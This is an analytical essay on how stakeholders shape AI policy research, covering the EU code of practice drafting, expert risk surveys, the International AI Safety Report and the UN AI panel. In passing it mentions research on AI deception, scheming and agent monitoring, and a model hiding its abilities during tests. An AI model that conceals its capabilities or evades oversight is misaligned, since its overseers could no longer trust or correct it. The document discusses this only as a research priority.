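The drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI tested whether an open invitation gives people equal influence. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, imposes duties on companies that provide models with many uses, and the voluntary code describes how they can comply. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code between September 2024 and July 2025.

The invitation was broad, but people had to sign up by 25 August, less than four weeks after the call opened. Nearly 1,000 people attended the first meeting, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The European Partnership for Democracy calculated in *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (2025) that civil society made up 11% of participants and industry nearly half.

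The law gave model providers and civil society different roles. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* quotes the relevant article, under which the Commission's AI Office may invite providers to help draw up a code, while civil society and others "may support the process". The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that providers had their own workshops with the experts, in addition to the general meetings, because they were the code's "main addressees". Its timetable shows a fourth round of these workshops in March 2025.

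The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl interviewed insiders and obtained lobbying papers for Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. Ordinary participants had to submit questions in advance and vote on which ones the AI Office should answer. During meetings, they couldn't unmute themselves or write comments, and could react to speakers only with emojis. Civil society got one workshop of its own, after the third draft, and one participant recalled officials saying that only minor changes were still possible.

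Google, however, complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. There was also a practical case for the extra workshops, because developers know their models best and would have to implement the code. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, since the law hadn't required the Commission to include civil society at all.

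The treatment of discrimination is the clearest evidence of unequal influence. Google and Microsoft argued, in identical wording, that large-scale illegal discrimination should move from the list of risks companies must assess to an optional list, and the third draft made that change. Civil society participants protested in 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025) that the draft had also made measures against child sexual abuse material voluntary.

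The final code included some of what civil society organisations wanted. *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, by the human rights group WITNESS, called parts of it an important answer to civil society's demands. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, said in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* that legislators had secured provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, but that model providers had won "important concessions". The European Partnership for Democracy still found the references to democracy too vague to act on.

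The companies' extra access may not explain the third draft. The Commission was trying to reduce regulation, and the US government was pressing it to go further. The experts may also have had their own reasons. Systematically comparing each group's submissions with the changes between drafts would give a firmer answer, and there is plenty to compare, since a survey on the first draft alone drew 354 responses.

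Even so, equal speaking time would probably not have produced equal influence. The code was voluntary, so companies could threaten not to sign it, and Meta did refuse. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" without the companies, so the drafters had to offer them enough to get their signatures. Rights groups could make no comparable threat. Reporters Without Borders left the process after the third draft, but other groups stayed because they feared the code would be weaker without them. Evidence of which comments had changed the text would have helped these groups decide whether to stay.

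### Groups without staff and groups in poorer countries

Many civil society groups had only one or two people to follow all four working groups drafting the EU's AI code of practice. The third draft arrived nearly a month late, on 11 March 2025, and written comments were due by 30 March. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that even some who praised the process as inclusive thought its speed and the technical knowledge it required were barriers. Better-staffed organisations could manage. For example, Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice* describes contributing to all four working groups and commenting on several drafts.

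A small group in this position needs a plain comparison of the new draft with the old one, published within a day or two, and someone who can answer technical questions. It has little use for a long paper on AI risk. Researchers could provide the comparison and the technical help to many groups at once.

Groups in poorer countries face these problems and others. Two of the 15 organisations at the Princeton meeting were African, from Senegal and South Africa, and none came from Asia or Latin America. Participants noted that many countries have no large AI developers but still experience AI's harms, and that richer countries may need to share training, data and infrastructure. They also recommended using ethnographers to help test models in less widely used languages, where a misunderstanding could let users bypass a model's safeguards.

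People in poorer countries also do some of the work behind AI products. At the National Academies workshop, Krystal Kauffman of the Distributed AI Research Institute described content moderators in Kenya who were watched so closely that they were afraid to take breaks from harmful material. Kauffman had not yet seen a successful case of data workers helping to design the tools they use, but said that members of Congress had asked data workers in 2023 to help draft questions to nine technology companies about working conditions. Companies can move such work to countries with weaker protections, so a study of one country could miss harm that occurs after the work moves.

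Researchers have mostly asked people in rich countries, so it is hard to say what else these groups need. Barnett and colleagues surveyed only Americans, and most of Kallina and colleagues' respondents were British. Inviting more people to meetings may not be safe, since ECNL and SocietyInside warn that in some countries attending a meeting about human rights can put a person in physical danger. A team in London or Washington could instead pay a local organisation to interview people privately in their own languages before the team chooses its research question.

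## Can experts' own priorities stand in for users' needs?

Consulting affected people before choosing a research question takes time and money, so research teams and funders may want to ask other experts instead. Experts are easier to reach than senators or rejected job applicants, and they know the technology better. If their priorities matched what users need, researchers could skip most interviews and workshops with users.

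Researchers and funders are also decision-makers. A funder with $10 million might have to choose between tests for dangerous abilities in AI models and a study of hiring audits, and would need to know which would do more good. A researcher who has a question and a grant still needs data, access to models and often people to study. Expert surveys and consensus documents mainly help with the funder's choice, though some also record what researchers lack.

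### How a Delphi study works

In the first round of a Delphi study, each expert answers the questions alone and gives reasons. The organisers then show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, with names removed, and the experts may revise their own answers. The organisers repeat this for one or more rounds. Because the answers are anonymous, nobody has to contradict a famous colleague in public, and reading the reasons helps people who misunderstood a question. But some experts may move towards the group's view just because others hold it.

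Saeri, Graham and colleagues used this method to compare 24 AI risks in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The team, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, recruited 272 experts in 37 countries. The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025 and could revise them in October and again in November. The researchers pre-filled each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but may have discouraged changes. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

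The researchers found these experts through their own database, nominations by colleagues, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Candidates needed two years of relevant experience or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 took part. Only 12 participants reported working in government and nine at a leading AI company, compared with 102 at universities. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but the researchers report that it did not influence the data or the analysis.

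### What the 272 experts concluded

Experts rated the severity of only the risks they knew about, so the number of people qualified to rate a risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

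Suppose an expert gives the five levels 10, 20, 30, 25 and 15 points. The expert's probability of catastrophe is 15%, and the severity score is (0.10 × 1) + (0.20 × 2) + (0.30 × 3) + (0.25 × 4) + (0.15 × 5) = 3.15 out of 5.

The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest severity under business as usual.

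| Risk | Severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The severity scores are so close that the order within the table means little. Under business as usual, experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%, including environmental harm and inequality. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) cautions against adding these probabilities, because the categories overlap. An AI-designed biological weapon, for instance, could count as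 both a dangerous capability and a weapon.

The probabilities may well be too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that subject experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than proven forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried. The scale also had a gap, with no level for a loss of $50 billion. The researchers described the mitigations so briefly that experts may have imagined quite different policies.

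Experts' ranking of risks also depends on the question they are asked. When every expert picked the three most worrying risks from the full list, weapons and cyberattacks came top with 27%, and competition fell out of the top five. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked twentieth by severity. A funder would support different research depending on which list they read.

The experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable seven kinds of people and organisations were to each risk and how responsible each was for addressing it. For nearly every risk, the median vulnerability was 4 or 5 for users of AI and for other affected people, such as job applicants rejected by hiring software. Affected people's responsibility was usually 2 or 3. Responsibility was 4 or 5 for developers of general-purpose models and for governments, regulators and standards bodies. The developers' vulnerability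 was typically 3 or 4.

Saeri and colleagues note that aviation and medicine also separate those who bear the risk from those who must prevent it, but that enforced standards and liability give the responsible parties reasons to act. They argue that such mechanisms are new or missing for AI. This argument is useful to a legislator who doubts that government should be involved. But the researchers didn't ask which measures would work or what they would cost, which is mostly what a senator who already accepts the danger needs to know.

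### Ranking research by what a grant could achieve

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked questions much closer to a funder's decision. They listed 105 technical research areas in AI reliability and security and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew. 53 researchers did so between December 2024 and March 2025.

Respondents rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with two statements about each area. The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that about $10 million of extra investment over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. The researchers multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25.

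| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Tests of cyberattack abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

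If one of the three people who rated the importance of forecasting had answered "neutral" instead of "strongly agree", forecasting would have dropped from first place to sixth. The general preference for testing and monitoring is more reliable. Nine of the top 15 areas involved testing or monitoring, and one of them, finding hidden abilities in models, was rated by 16 people and scored 4.38 for importance and 4.25 for tractability.

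A funder with a bigger budget could look at areas that scored well on importance but poorly on tractability. Controlling access to AI models, for example, scored 4.75 on importance and 2.75 on tractability. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that security work like this needs larger, multi-year programmes, which governments are well placed to fund.

Of the 53 respondents, 52 gave at least one area 4 or more on both scales. O'Brien and colleagues took this as a sign that funders have plenty of good opportunities. But respondents chose which areas to rate, so the scores may also reflect people's high opinion of their own field. The researchers couldn't check this because the survey was anonymous.

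They also deliberately left out governance and social research, so the ranking could not have included a study of whether New Jersey's audits would change who gets hired, however useful that study might be to the senator. Only one respondent reported working mainly for government.

### What researchers need from governments

Researchers also need skilled colleagues and access to advanced models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that governments subsidise this access and list research gaps as official priorities, much as British departments list their areas of research interest.

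In May 2026, more than 100 people from 13 countries met in Singapore to update an international consensus on AI safety research, first drawn up there in 2025. They came from AI companies, universities, government institutes and civil society. The organisers drafted a text from the *International AI Safety Report* and other recent lists of priorities, sent it to all the participants, and revised it several times in response to their comments. Some of the discussion took place in person, without the anonymity of a Delphi study. The participants agreed on a broad agenda but not on which parts should come first, so the result is less useful to a funder choosing between projects.

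The experts' clearest request to governments was for rules or systems that make leading developers report more about their work, so that researchers have evidence to study. They also wanted shared reporting of incidents and secure ways for outsiders to test models without exposing companies' secrets. The public registry in New Jersey's S4075 would provide something similar on a small scale.

The Singapore participants also linked their research priorities to seven policy areas, which did not include discrimination. In one of them, child safety, they considered the science fairly mature and thought the main obstacle was getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards. An official with a child safety budget should know this before commissioning more research.

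Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, found that researchers see a gap in evidence about AI's effects on people. They surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17, mostly recruited through a conference. They asked about "human research", which collects data directly from people through methods such as interviews, experiments and fieldwork. A policy manager at a non-profit told them that the studies needed for AI policy are "non-existent yet", and an academic who works on governance made a similar point. These are only two opinions, and people who agreed to an interview probably already favoured human research, but both opinions are consistent with the case of hiring audits.

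In the survey, researchers said they would value doing more human research than they do now. The biggest barrier was lack of time, followed by funding and access to participants. After losing a grant, one interviewee abandoned a study that would have cost about $300,000, while another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. Technical researchers valued human methods less than social researchers did. Some junior researchers had advisers who discouraged such work. One of them, a doctoral student, planned to include questions about society while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research.

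Funders therefore shouldn't assume that what researchers publish shows what they think is important. Researchers' stated and revealed priorities can differ, as officials' can. For example, a call for proposals that funds only cheap, quick projects will attract few studies of people.

### What experts see and what they miss

The best reason to rely on experts is that they know about risks that users don't. The state committee reports never mentioned AI pursuing its own goals, though many research documents did. A legislator who has never heard of a model hiding its abilities during a test won't ask for research on how to detect it. The Singapore participants wrote that researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to reduce the risk. But they also wrote that market incentives alone had not been enough to make companies act, so another warning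 might not have helped.

The choice of experts also affects the answer. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were the least worried about catastrophe. Learning about the subject may make people more worried, or worried people may be more likely to study it. Either way, a panel of people who have worked on AI risk for two years will probably give more alarming answers than a general panel of machine-learning researchers. Few people on either panel would know what a state senator must vote on this year.

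Experts' lack of knowledge about pending decisions is the most serious problem with using them as substitutes for users. A severity score doesn't show whether a study could change someone's choice in time. Hiring discrimination isn't among the experts' five most severe risks, so a funder who followed their ranking might pass over a study of audits while New Jersey's bill could still change. A study of a much more severe risk might not affect any decision.

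Expert rankings become vague when turned into advice for a particular user. Burnham, in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, presents the MIT results to business leaders as two questions: what AI systems can now do, and whether competition is pushing companies to deploy them too fast. These are sensible questions for a board, but an employer choosing a screening tool would still need to know that tool's error rates.

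Experts' priorities are a better substitute for users' needs when the decision is technical. A government institute choosing which dangerous abilities to test for could learn a lot from O'Brien and colleagues' ranking, especially if its staff checked the areas that few experts rated. For legislators, researchers would do better to ask open questions in an interview first, then use expert rankings to choose which unfamiliar risks to raise.

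### Comparing experts and users directly

A proper test would give experts and decision-makers the same list of perhaps 24 research questions at the same time. Both groups would use best–worst scaling to rank the questions by how serious a problem each one addresses. The decision-makers would then say which findings could change a choice they expect to make in the next year, and the experts would try to predict those answers. If the groups disagreed about seriousness, one of them might lack information. If the experts predicted the decision-makers' answers well, funders could rely on experts with more confidence.

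The researchers would need to report results for legislators, regulators and companies separately, because an average could hide important differences between them. They should also include some officials who have shown no interest in AI.

No published study appears to have done this. The state committee study compared what documents mentioned, not how people ranked the risks. Hatz and colleagues asked American local officials what they expected from AI between 2025 and 2050, and 83% expected more surveillance, 69% more misinformation and 64% weaker data security. These answers are hard to compare with those of the 272 experts, who put more weight on weapons and dangerous capabilities. The officials answered in 2022 and 2023, were asked about a longer period, and said what they thought would happen, not how severe it would be.

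The MIT team's next step is to examine public documents from AI developers and large companies to see whether their responses to each risk match the experts' level of concern. This makes the experts' priorities the standard for judging organisations. A company that has done little about a risk experts rank highly may be neglecting it, or may not know of anything useful to do, and the documents alone are unlikely to show which.

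## How does engagement change research, and can it compromise independence?

When researchers learn that users want something different, they can change what they study, how they present it or how often they publish. But it can be hard to show that users caused a particular change. The best evidence is a record of the original plan, the request and the revision. In Amsterdam, for example, residents asked for lights on the scan bikes and the city added them. Researchers often publish only the finished version, perhaps with a line about consultation in the foreword.

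### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, a *scientific assessment* that appointed experts write for governments, grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. It has more than 30 writers and is chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain that outside specialists comment on early drafts before three groups review a full draft. The first group is a panel of experts nominated by 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The second consists of senior scientific advisers, and the third of representatives from industry and civil society. The writers decide which comments to accept.

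Users therefore take part mainly as reviewers. For the 2026 edition, the reviewers included 18 companies, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, and 30 organisations listed as civil society. The civil society list is broad enough to include the research organisation RAND and NASSCOM, the trade association of India's software industry, but it has no trade union. Readers can't tell what any reviewer changed without seeing the reviewers' comments and the writers' replies.

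The first visible change came in October 2025, when the team began to publish shorter Key Updates between annual editions. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl gave the pace of AI as the reason. When the first edition appeared in January 2025, reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, were new and their implications were uncertain. By October, developers were training all the major general-purpose models to reason this way. Between January and August, the length of software tasks that the best systems could complete with a 50% success rate rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours.

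The three writers wanted policymakers to have timely evidence, and timeliness is part of what decision-makers need from research. But they didn't mention any policymaker asking for updates, and the speed of AI progress would have been reason enough to publish them.

The 2026 edition changed more. Bengio wrote in the foreword that the team wanted to make it more useful and accessible. The edition added scenarios and forecasts to show policymakers the range of possible outcomes, based on new research by the OECD and the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute. These additions respond to a problem that policymakers have, at least as the writers understood it, but the new research also made them possible.

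Bengio directly linked only one change to engagement. "Following extensive consultation", the team narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The foreword doesn't say whom the team consulted or what those people asked for, and it gives two other reasons for the change: careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and a narrower report would overlap less with the work of a new UN panel. The consultation probably contributed, but the team might have made the same choice without it.

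The second edition drops bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright but keeps cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, effects on jobs and risks to human autonomy. This matters little to a government institute that tests advanced models, but it removes the most relevant material for a New Jersey senator voting on hiring audits, a county board considering a data centre or a publisher negotiating over the use of its articles to train AI. American state committees mentioned bias far more often than loss of control, so the second edition is probably less useful to them than the first.

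The narrower scope may still be the right choice, because a report that covers everything takes longer to write and may cover each subject in little depth. But "extensive consultation" could produce opposite results depending on who was consulted, so the team should publish a list of those people and a summary of what they wanted.

### The MIT AI Risk Initiative

The MIT AI Risk Initiative, the group behind the ranking by 272 experts, began with a database of risks. That database now holds more than 1,600 risks from over 65 documents, according to the group's *About Us* page. The group has added a classification of measures to reduce risks, a tracker of incidents in which AI has caused harm, and a map that connects laws and other governance documents to the risks they address. It is also reviewing how companies respond to AI risks.

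A compliance officer might ask, in roughly this order, what could go wrong, what to do about it, whether it has happened elsewhere, and what the law requires, but researchers could have come up with that list without consulting one. The July 2025 draft of *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* reported "growing demand" for a comprehensive collection of measures but didn't say who wanted one, how many people had asked, or how the team knew. Mengesha and colleagues, by contrast, said how many risk professionals they had consulted about incident data and what different groups wanted, so readers could judge how strong the evidence was.

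The team released the July draft for comment and particularly wanted help with two categories it thought too broad, "risk management" and "testing and auditing", which together held 252 of the 831 measures. It suggested several ways to divide them, such as separating tests done before a model's release from those done afterwards.

The December 2025 version of *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* has the same 13 source documents, 831 measures and 23 subcategories as the July draft. Both broad categories kept their names and definitions. One addition is a table showing whether each source document connects its measures to particular risks, which seven do explicitly. The team had already called for more work on those connections in the July draft, so its own plans explain the table at least as well as outside comments do. Comments have not visibly changed the structure of the classification so far,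 but they may have more effect when the team makes the revisions it intended to make after a fuller review of the literature.

The initiative reports more than 370,000 website users, 800,000 page views, 360 citations, and 50 presentations and other engagements, including talks at NIST and the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. Users viewed about two pages each on average, so many probably took only a quick look. The 500 expressions of interest in collaboration are a better sign of demand, because writing to a research group takes some effort, but neither they nor the other figures show that anyone made a different decision.

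One of the initiative's testimonials comes closer. Ian Eisenberg of Credo AI, which sells software for governing AI, wrote that the database gave the company a starting point for its own list of risks and that the classification of measures influenced how it organised its controls. This is instrumental use, although the decision concerned a product's design and the initiative chose which testimonials to print. Eisenberg was also the lead author of one of the 13 documents behind the classification, so Credo AI helped to supply material that it later used. Exchanges like this can improve research, but they can also make a company's categories look more widely accepted than they are.

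### Relationships and "translation"

*Troubling translation* (Oduro, Marwick and colleagues, 2025) questions the common advice that researchers should "translate" their findings for policymakers. It examines two organisations that bring government into contact with sociotechnical researchers, who study AI together with the social and economic conditions in which people use it.

The first was a consortium that NIST set up around the US AI Safety Institute. Its more than 280 member organisations were supposed to develop guidelines and standards for measuring AI. It was meant to include many disciplines and interests, but Tech Policy Press' *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable Tech Innovators* complained that industry's dominance had a "chilling effect".

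The second was the Public Technology Leadership Collaborative, a network of more than 500 scholars, practitioners and government leaders. Data & Society's *Public Technology Leadership Collaborative* describes a programme that matches officials with experts and responds quickly to policy developments. The programme works with governors' offices, agencies, legislators and representatives of state attorneys general, and tries to build trust among its members.

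Oduro and colleagues concluded that simpler communication isn't enough, and that researchers also need relationships with officials and have to deal with the unequal positions of academics, policymakers and practitioners. Simpler communication probably falls short partly because it begins only once a study is finished. It can help a New Jersey senator's aide understand a paper on biased screening, but it can't turn that paper into a study of what audits do. An aide who already knows the researcher can ask for a study of audits before the researcher has settled on a topic.

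Formal membership doesn't guarantee that kind of contact. In a consortium of 280 organisations, a large company can pay someone to attend every working group, while an academic has to fit the meetings around teaching. Oduro and colleagues therefore recommend existing government mechanisms for bringing researchers into policymaking, though many academics may not know about them.

Two cases can't show how much relationships matter compared with clear writing, because nobody observed similar researchers who had only one or the other. Three of the four authors also work at Data & Society, whose staff work closely with the collaborative, so they know the network well but have an interest in its success. Relationships also carry a risk that clear writing doesn't, because a researcher who depends on a friendly office for information may hesitate to publish something that embarrasses it.

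### What co-production can cost

*Co-production* is research in which users share in setting the question, doing the work or interpreting the results. In *The dark side of coproduction* (2019), Kathryn Oliver, Anita Kothari and Nicholas Mays objected that health researchers had written a great deal about its benefits and little about its drawbacks. They identified drawbacks for the research process, the research itself, people's careers, people personally, and the wider cause of scholarship.

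Suppose a university team studies hiring audits jointly with New Jersey Senate staff, two employers and a group representing job applicants. The partners would need months to agree on a question, and the audit bill might die in the meantime. They might settle on a question that offends nobody, such as how employers feel about audits, instead of whether audits reduce discrimination. A junior researcher could spend a year in meetings without producing a paper, and an aide could get into trouble for supporting a study that embarrassed the senator. The researchers would probably have to settle disputes between the employers and the applicants' group, which can be exhausting. If the employers appeared to have shaped the study, people might trust the university's other work less too.

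Oliver, Kothari and Mays advised caution about co-production until there is better evidence, but they did not tell researchers to avoid it. They recommended that researchers decide what they want it to achieve and for whom, choose a method that suits that aim, and evaluate whether it worked.

Their article is an argument and doesn't measure how often these problems occur. Williams, Sarre and colleagues (2020), in *Lost in the shadows*, replied that it had lumped together very different kinds of collaboration and that many of the problems come from how universities work. A university could, for example, give junior staff credit for time spent with partners. This is a fair point about who should fix the problems, but a researcher deciding whether to start a joint project next month would still face them.

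The risk to independence is probably greatest when a partner controls something the researchers can't get elsewhere. Health researchers who fall out with one hospital can often approach another, but a company can end a study of its unreleased model by withdrawing access.

### Advocates and honest brokers

Researchers can work with decision-makers and remain independent. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), Roger Pielke, who worked with Sarewitz on the supply of and demand for climate research, described four roles for experts. The table applies them to a researcher who studies hiring audits.

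| Role | What the researcher does about S4075 |
|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Publishes findings on hiring software and leaves legislators to find them |
| Science arbiter | Answers factual questions, such as how many New York employers posted an audit |
| Issue advocate | Argues that the Senate should pass or reject the bill |
| Honest broker of policy alternatives | Sets out several options and the evidence on each |

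An advocate tries to narrow the choice, while an honest broker tries to widen or at least clarify it. If the senator asked only about audits, the broker would also describe a duty to notify applicants, a ban on some tools, better enforcement of existing discrimination law and leaving things as they are. Engagement helps the broker learn which options are realistic, but it could also tempt the broker to leave out any that the senator's office dislikes.

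Pielke thought all four roles could be legitimate, but he worried about "stealth issue advocacy", in which experts claim to present only the science while using it to promote a policy they prefer. Legislators have a reason to check the evidence when a researcher openly campaigns for audits, but not when the researcher claims to be neutral while campaigning.

Listing the options still requires judgement, because somebody has to decide which ones are realistic. Pielke thought that a group of experts with different views could usually do this better than one person. That advantage depends on the group showing readers where its members disagree.

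### The UN panel's first report

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on that principle in 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who come from all regions, in February 2026. Its reports are supposed to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and to record where scientists agree and disagree. The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), less than a week before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. By then, its members had held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online.

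Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. Two other members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report. The overlap should help the two groups divide up the subject, but it also means that agreement between their reports is not fully independent confirmation.

Governments changed the content of the UN report in at least one way. The resolution that created the panel restricts it to non-military matters, so its report leaves out autonomous weapons and other military uses of AI. Because the panel discloses this restriction and quotes the resolution, readers know to look elsewhere for those topics.

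Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, asked why the panel's report gave so much prominence to the most advanced AI and to catastrophic risks, and much less to the harms and inequalities of existing systems. They noted that this emphasis matched the research interests of some prominent members, and that the panel had not explained how it chose and ranked its topics. The imbalance matters more now that the International AI Safety Report has left bias and the environment to others. The UN panel covers human rights and the environment, and plans a separate brief on the latter, but a senator interested in hiring discrimination could find both reports thin on the subject.

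The UN's scientific panel on AI describes AI systems broadly as machines that "perceive, learn and act". Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* objected that this definition draws attention away from the people who build and direct the systems, and attributed it to co-chair Bengio's concern with existential risk. But computer scientists have long defined AI in similar terms, so a panel with a different co-chair might well have written the same sentence. The panel's members are the people who can explain the choice, because UN Secretary-General António Guterres had told them that they would set their own priorities and working methods, according to the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*.

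Tucker and colleagues also accused the panel of smoothing over disagreement. The panel described its report as a "broad consensus" that no member had to endorse in every detail. It did identify some disputes in the research. For instance, forecasts of AI's effect on productivity differ greatly because economists make different assumptions about how quickly firms will adopt AI and what new tasks it will create. But readers can't see where the 40 members themselves disagreed, and a legislator might reasonably treat a finding with two dissenters differently from one with 15.

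Funding caused a further dispute. The panel thanked the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which draws on the fortune of eBay's founder. Tucker and colleagues pointed out that the panel gave no amounts or conditions and published no declarations of members' interests, but added that this was not evidence of capture. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after Byline Times investigated the panel's links to people who had funded OpenAI and Anthropic. Such links are a good reason to check how the panel treated those companies, but they don't show that a donor changed a finding.

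Industry could also influence the panel through the evidence the panel uses. Tucker and colleagues noted that the panel warned about developers testing their own systems, yet relied heavily on benchmark scores and other figures from developers or groups close to them. Even a panel with no industry members or donors would face this problem, because developers hold much of the best data.

The UN has interests of its own. The panel called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuing talks between developers, governments and scientists, and judged existing alternatives, such as the AI summits and international standards bodies, to be partial and ad hoc. The panel may be right, but readers need to know how it reached that judgement, because its secretariat sits in a UN office with its own policy mandate and nine UN staff served as rapporteurs for the report. The panel did take one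 precaution, which was to have three drafting staff answer to its members on the substance of the text.

McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, raised the more basic objection that the panel's "non-political" mandate covers political questions, such as how countries should build computing capacity and attract private investment. Evidence about a data centre's cost and ownership can't settle whether a country should accept dependence on a foreign company in return for faster access to AI. On such questions, the panel could act as an honest broker by setting out the consequences of each choice.

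### The case for involving governments

In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke argues that too little government involvement can also cause a panel to fail. Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Governments are more likely to accept findings from a body that responds to their priorities and represents their circumstances. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, which did not address governments' questions and went unread, supports this argument.

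During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The negotiators could not agree on detailed principles and left the panel to write its own rules. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and its biodiversity counterpart, IPBES, give governments a much larger role.

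| Assessment | What governments do | Who controls the findings | Usual cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Help set questions, review drafts, approve the summary for policymakers | Experts, although governments approve the wording of the summary | Six to seven years |
| IPBES | Much the same | Much the same | About three years |
| International AI Safety Report | Nominate experts who comment on a draft | The writing team | One year, with shorter updates |
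| UN panel on AI | Set the mandate and appoint the members | The panel | One year, with briefs on particular topics |

Governments approve the IPCC's summary line by line, which Tucker and colleagues consider the IPCC's most serious independence problem. Reaching approval also takes years, and Oweke reports that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. The benefit is that a government will find it awkward to reject a sentence it has approved. AI assessments are faster and leave experts in control, but they commit governments to very little. The United States, for example, declined to back the 2026 International AI Safety Report.

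Supporters of the UN panel can point to a different source of legitimacy, its creation by all 193 member states. Tech Policy Press' *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* contrasts this with a G7 summit at which national leaders met technology executives. Most UN member states have no leading AI company and few experts who could assess one, so they have more to gain from a shared report than the US or China does.

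Line-by-line approval would be a poor choice for AI, because a summary could be out of date before governments had agreed on it. Governments have other ways to influence which questions the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI studies. According to a United Nations transcript, the panel updates the General Assembly up to twice a year in an interactive session. On its *Preliminary Report* page, the panel promises more consultation before the next annual report, which will inform a second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027. Governments could use these occasions to say which decisions they face, and leave the panel to assess the evidence.

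### Safeguards

Disclosure of interests is the easiest safeguard to introduce. Tucker and colleagues describe existing practices that vary in openness. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' declarations, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, and the IPCC keeps declarations confidential but has a committee review them. They recommend that the UN panel adopt the most open of these practices and also disclose the amount and conditions of every donation.

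Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. Oweke counted four panel members whose main jobs are at big American technology companies. Publishing that fact would not stop one of them from drafting a passage about their own employer. Tucker and colleagues therefore also want rules on when members must step aside, pooled funding that doesn't tie a donor to a particular output, and a clear separation between the panel's scientific work and its secretariat.

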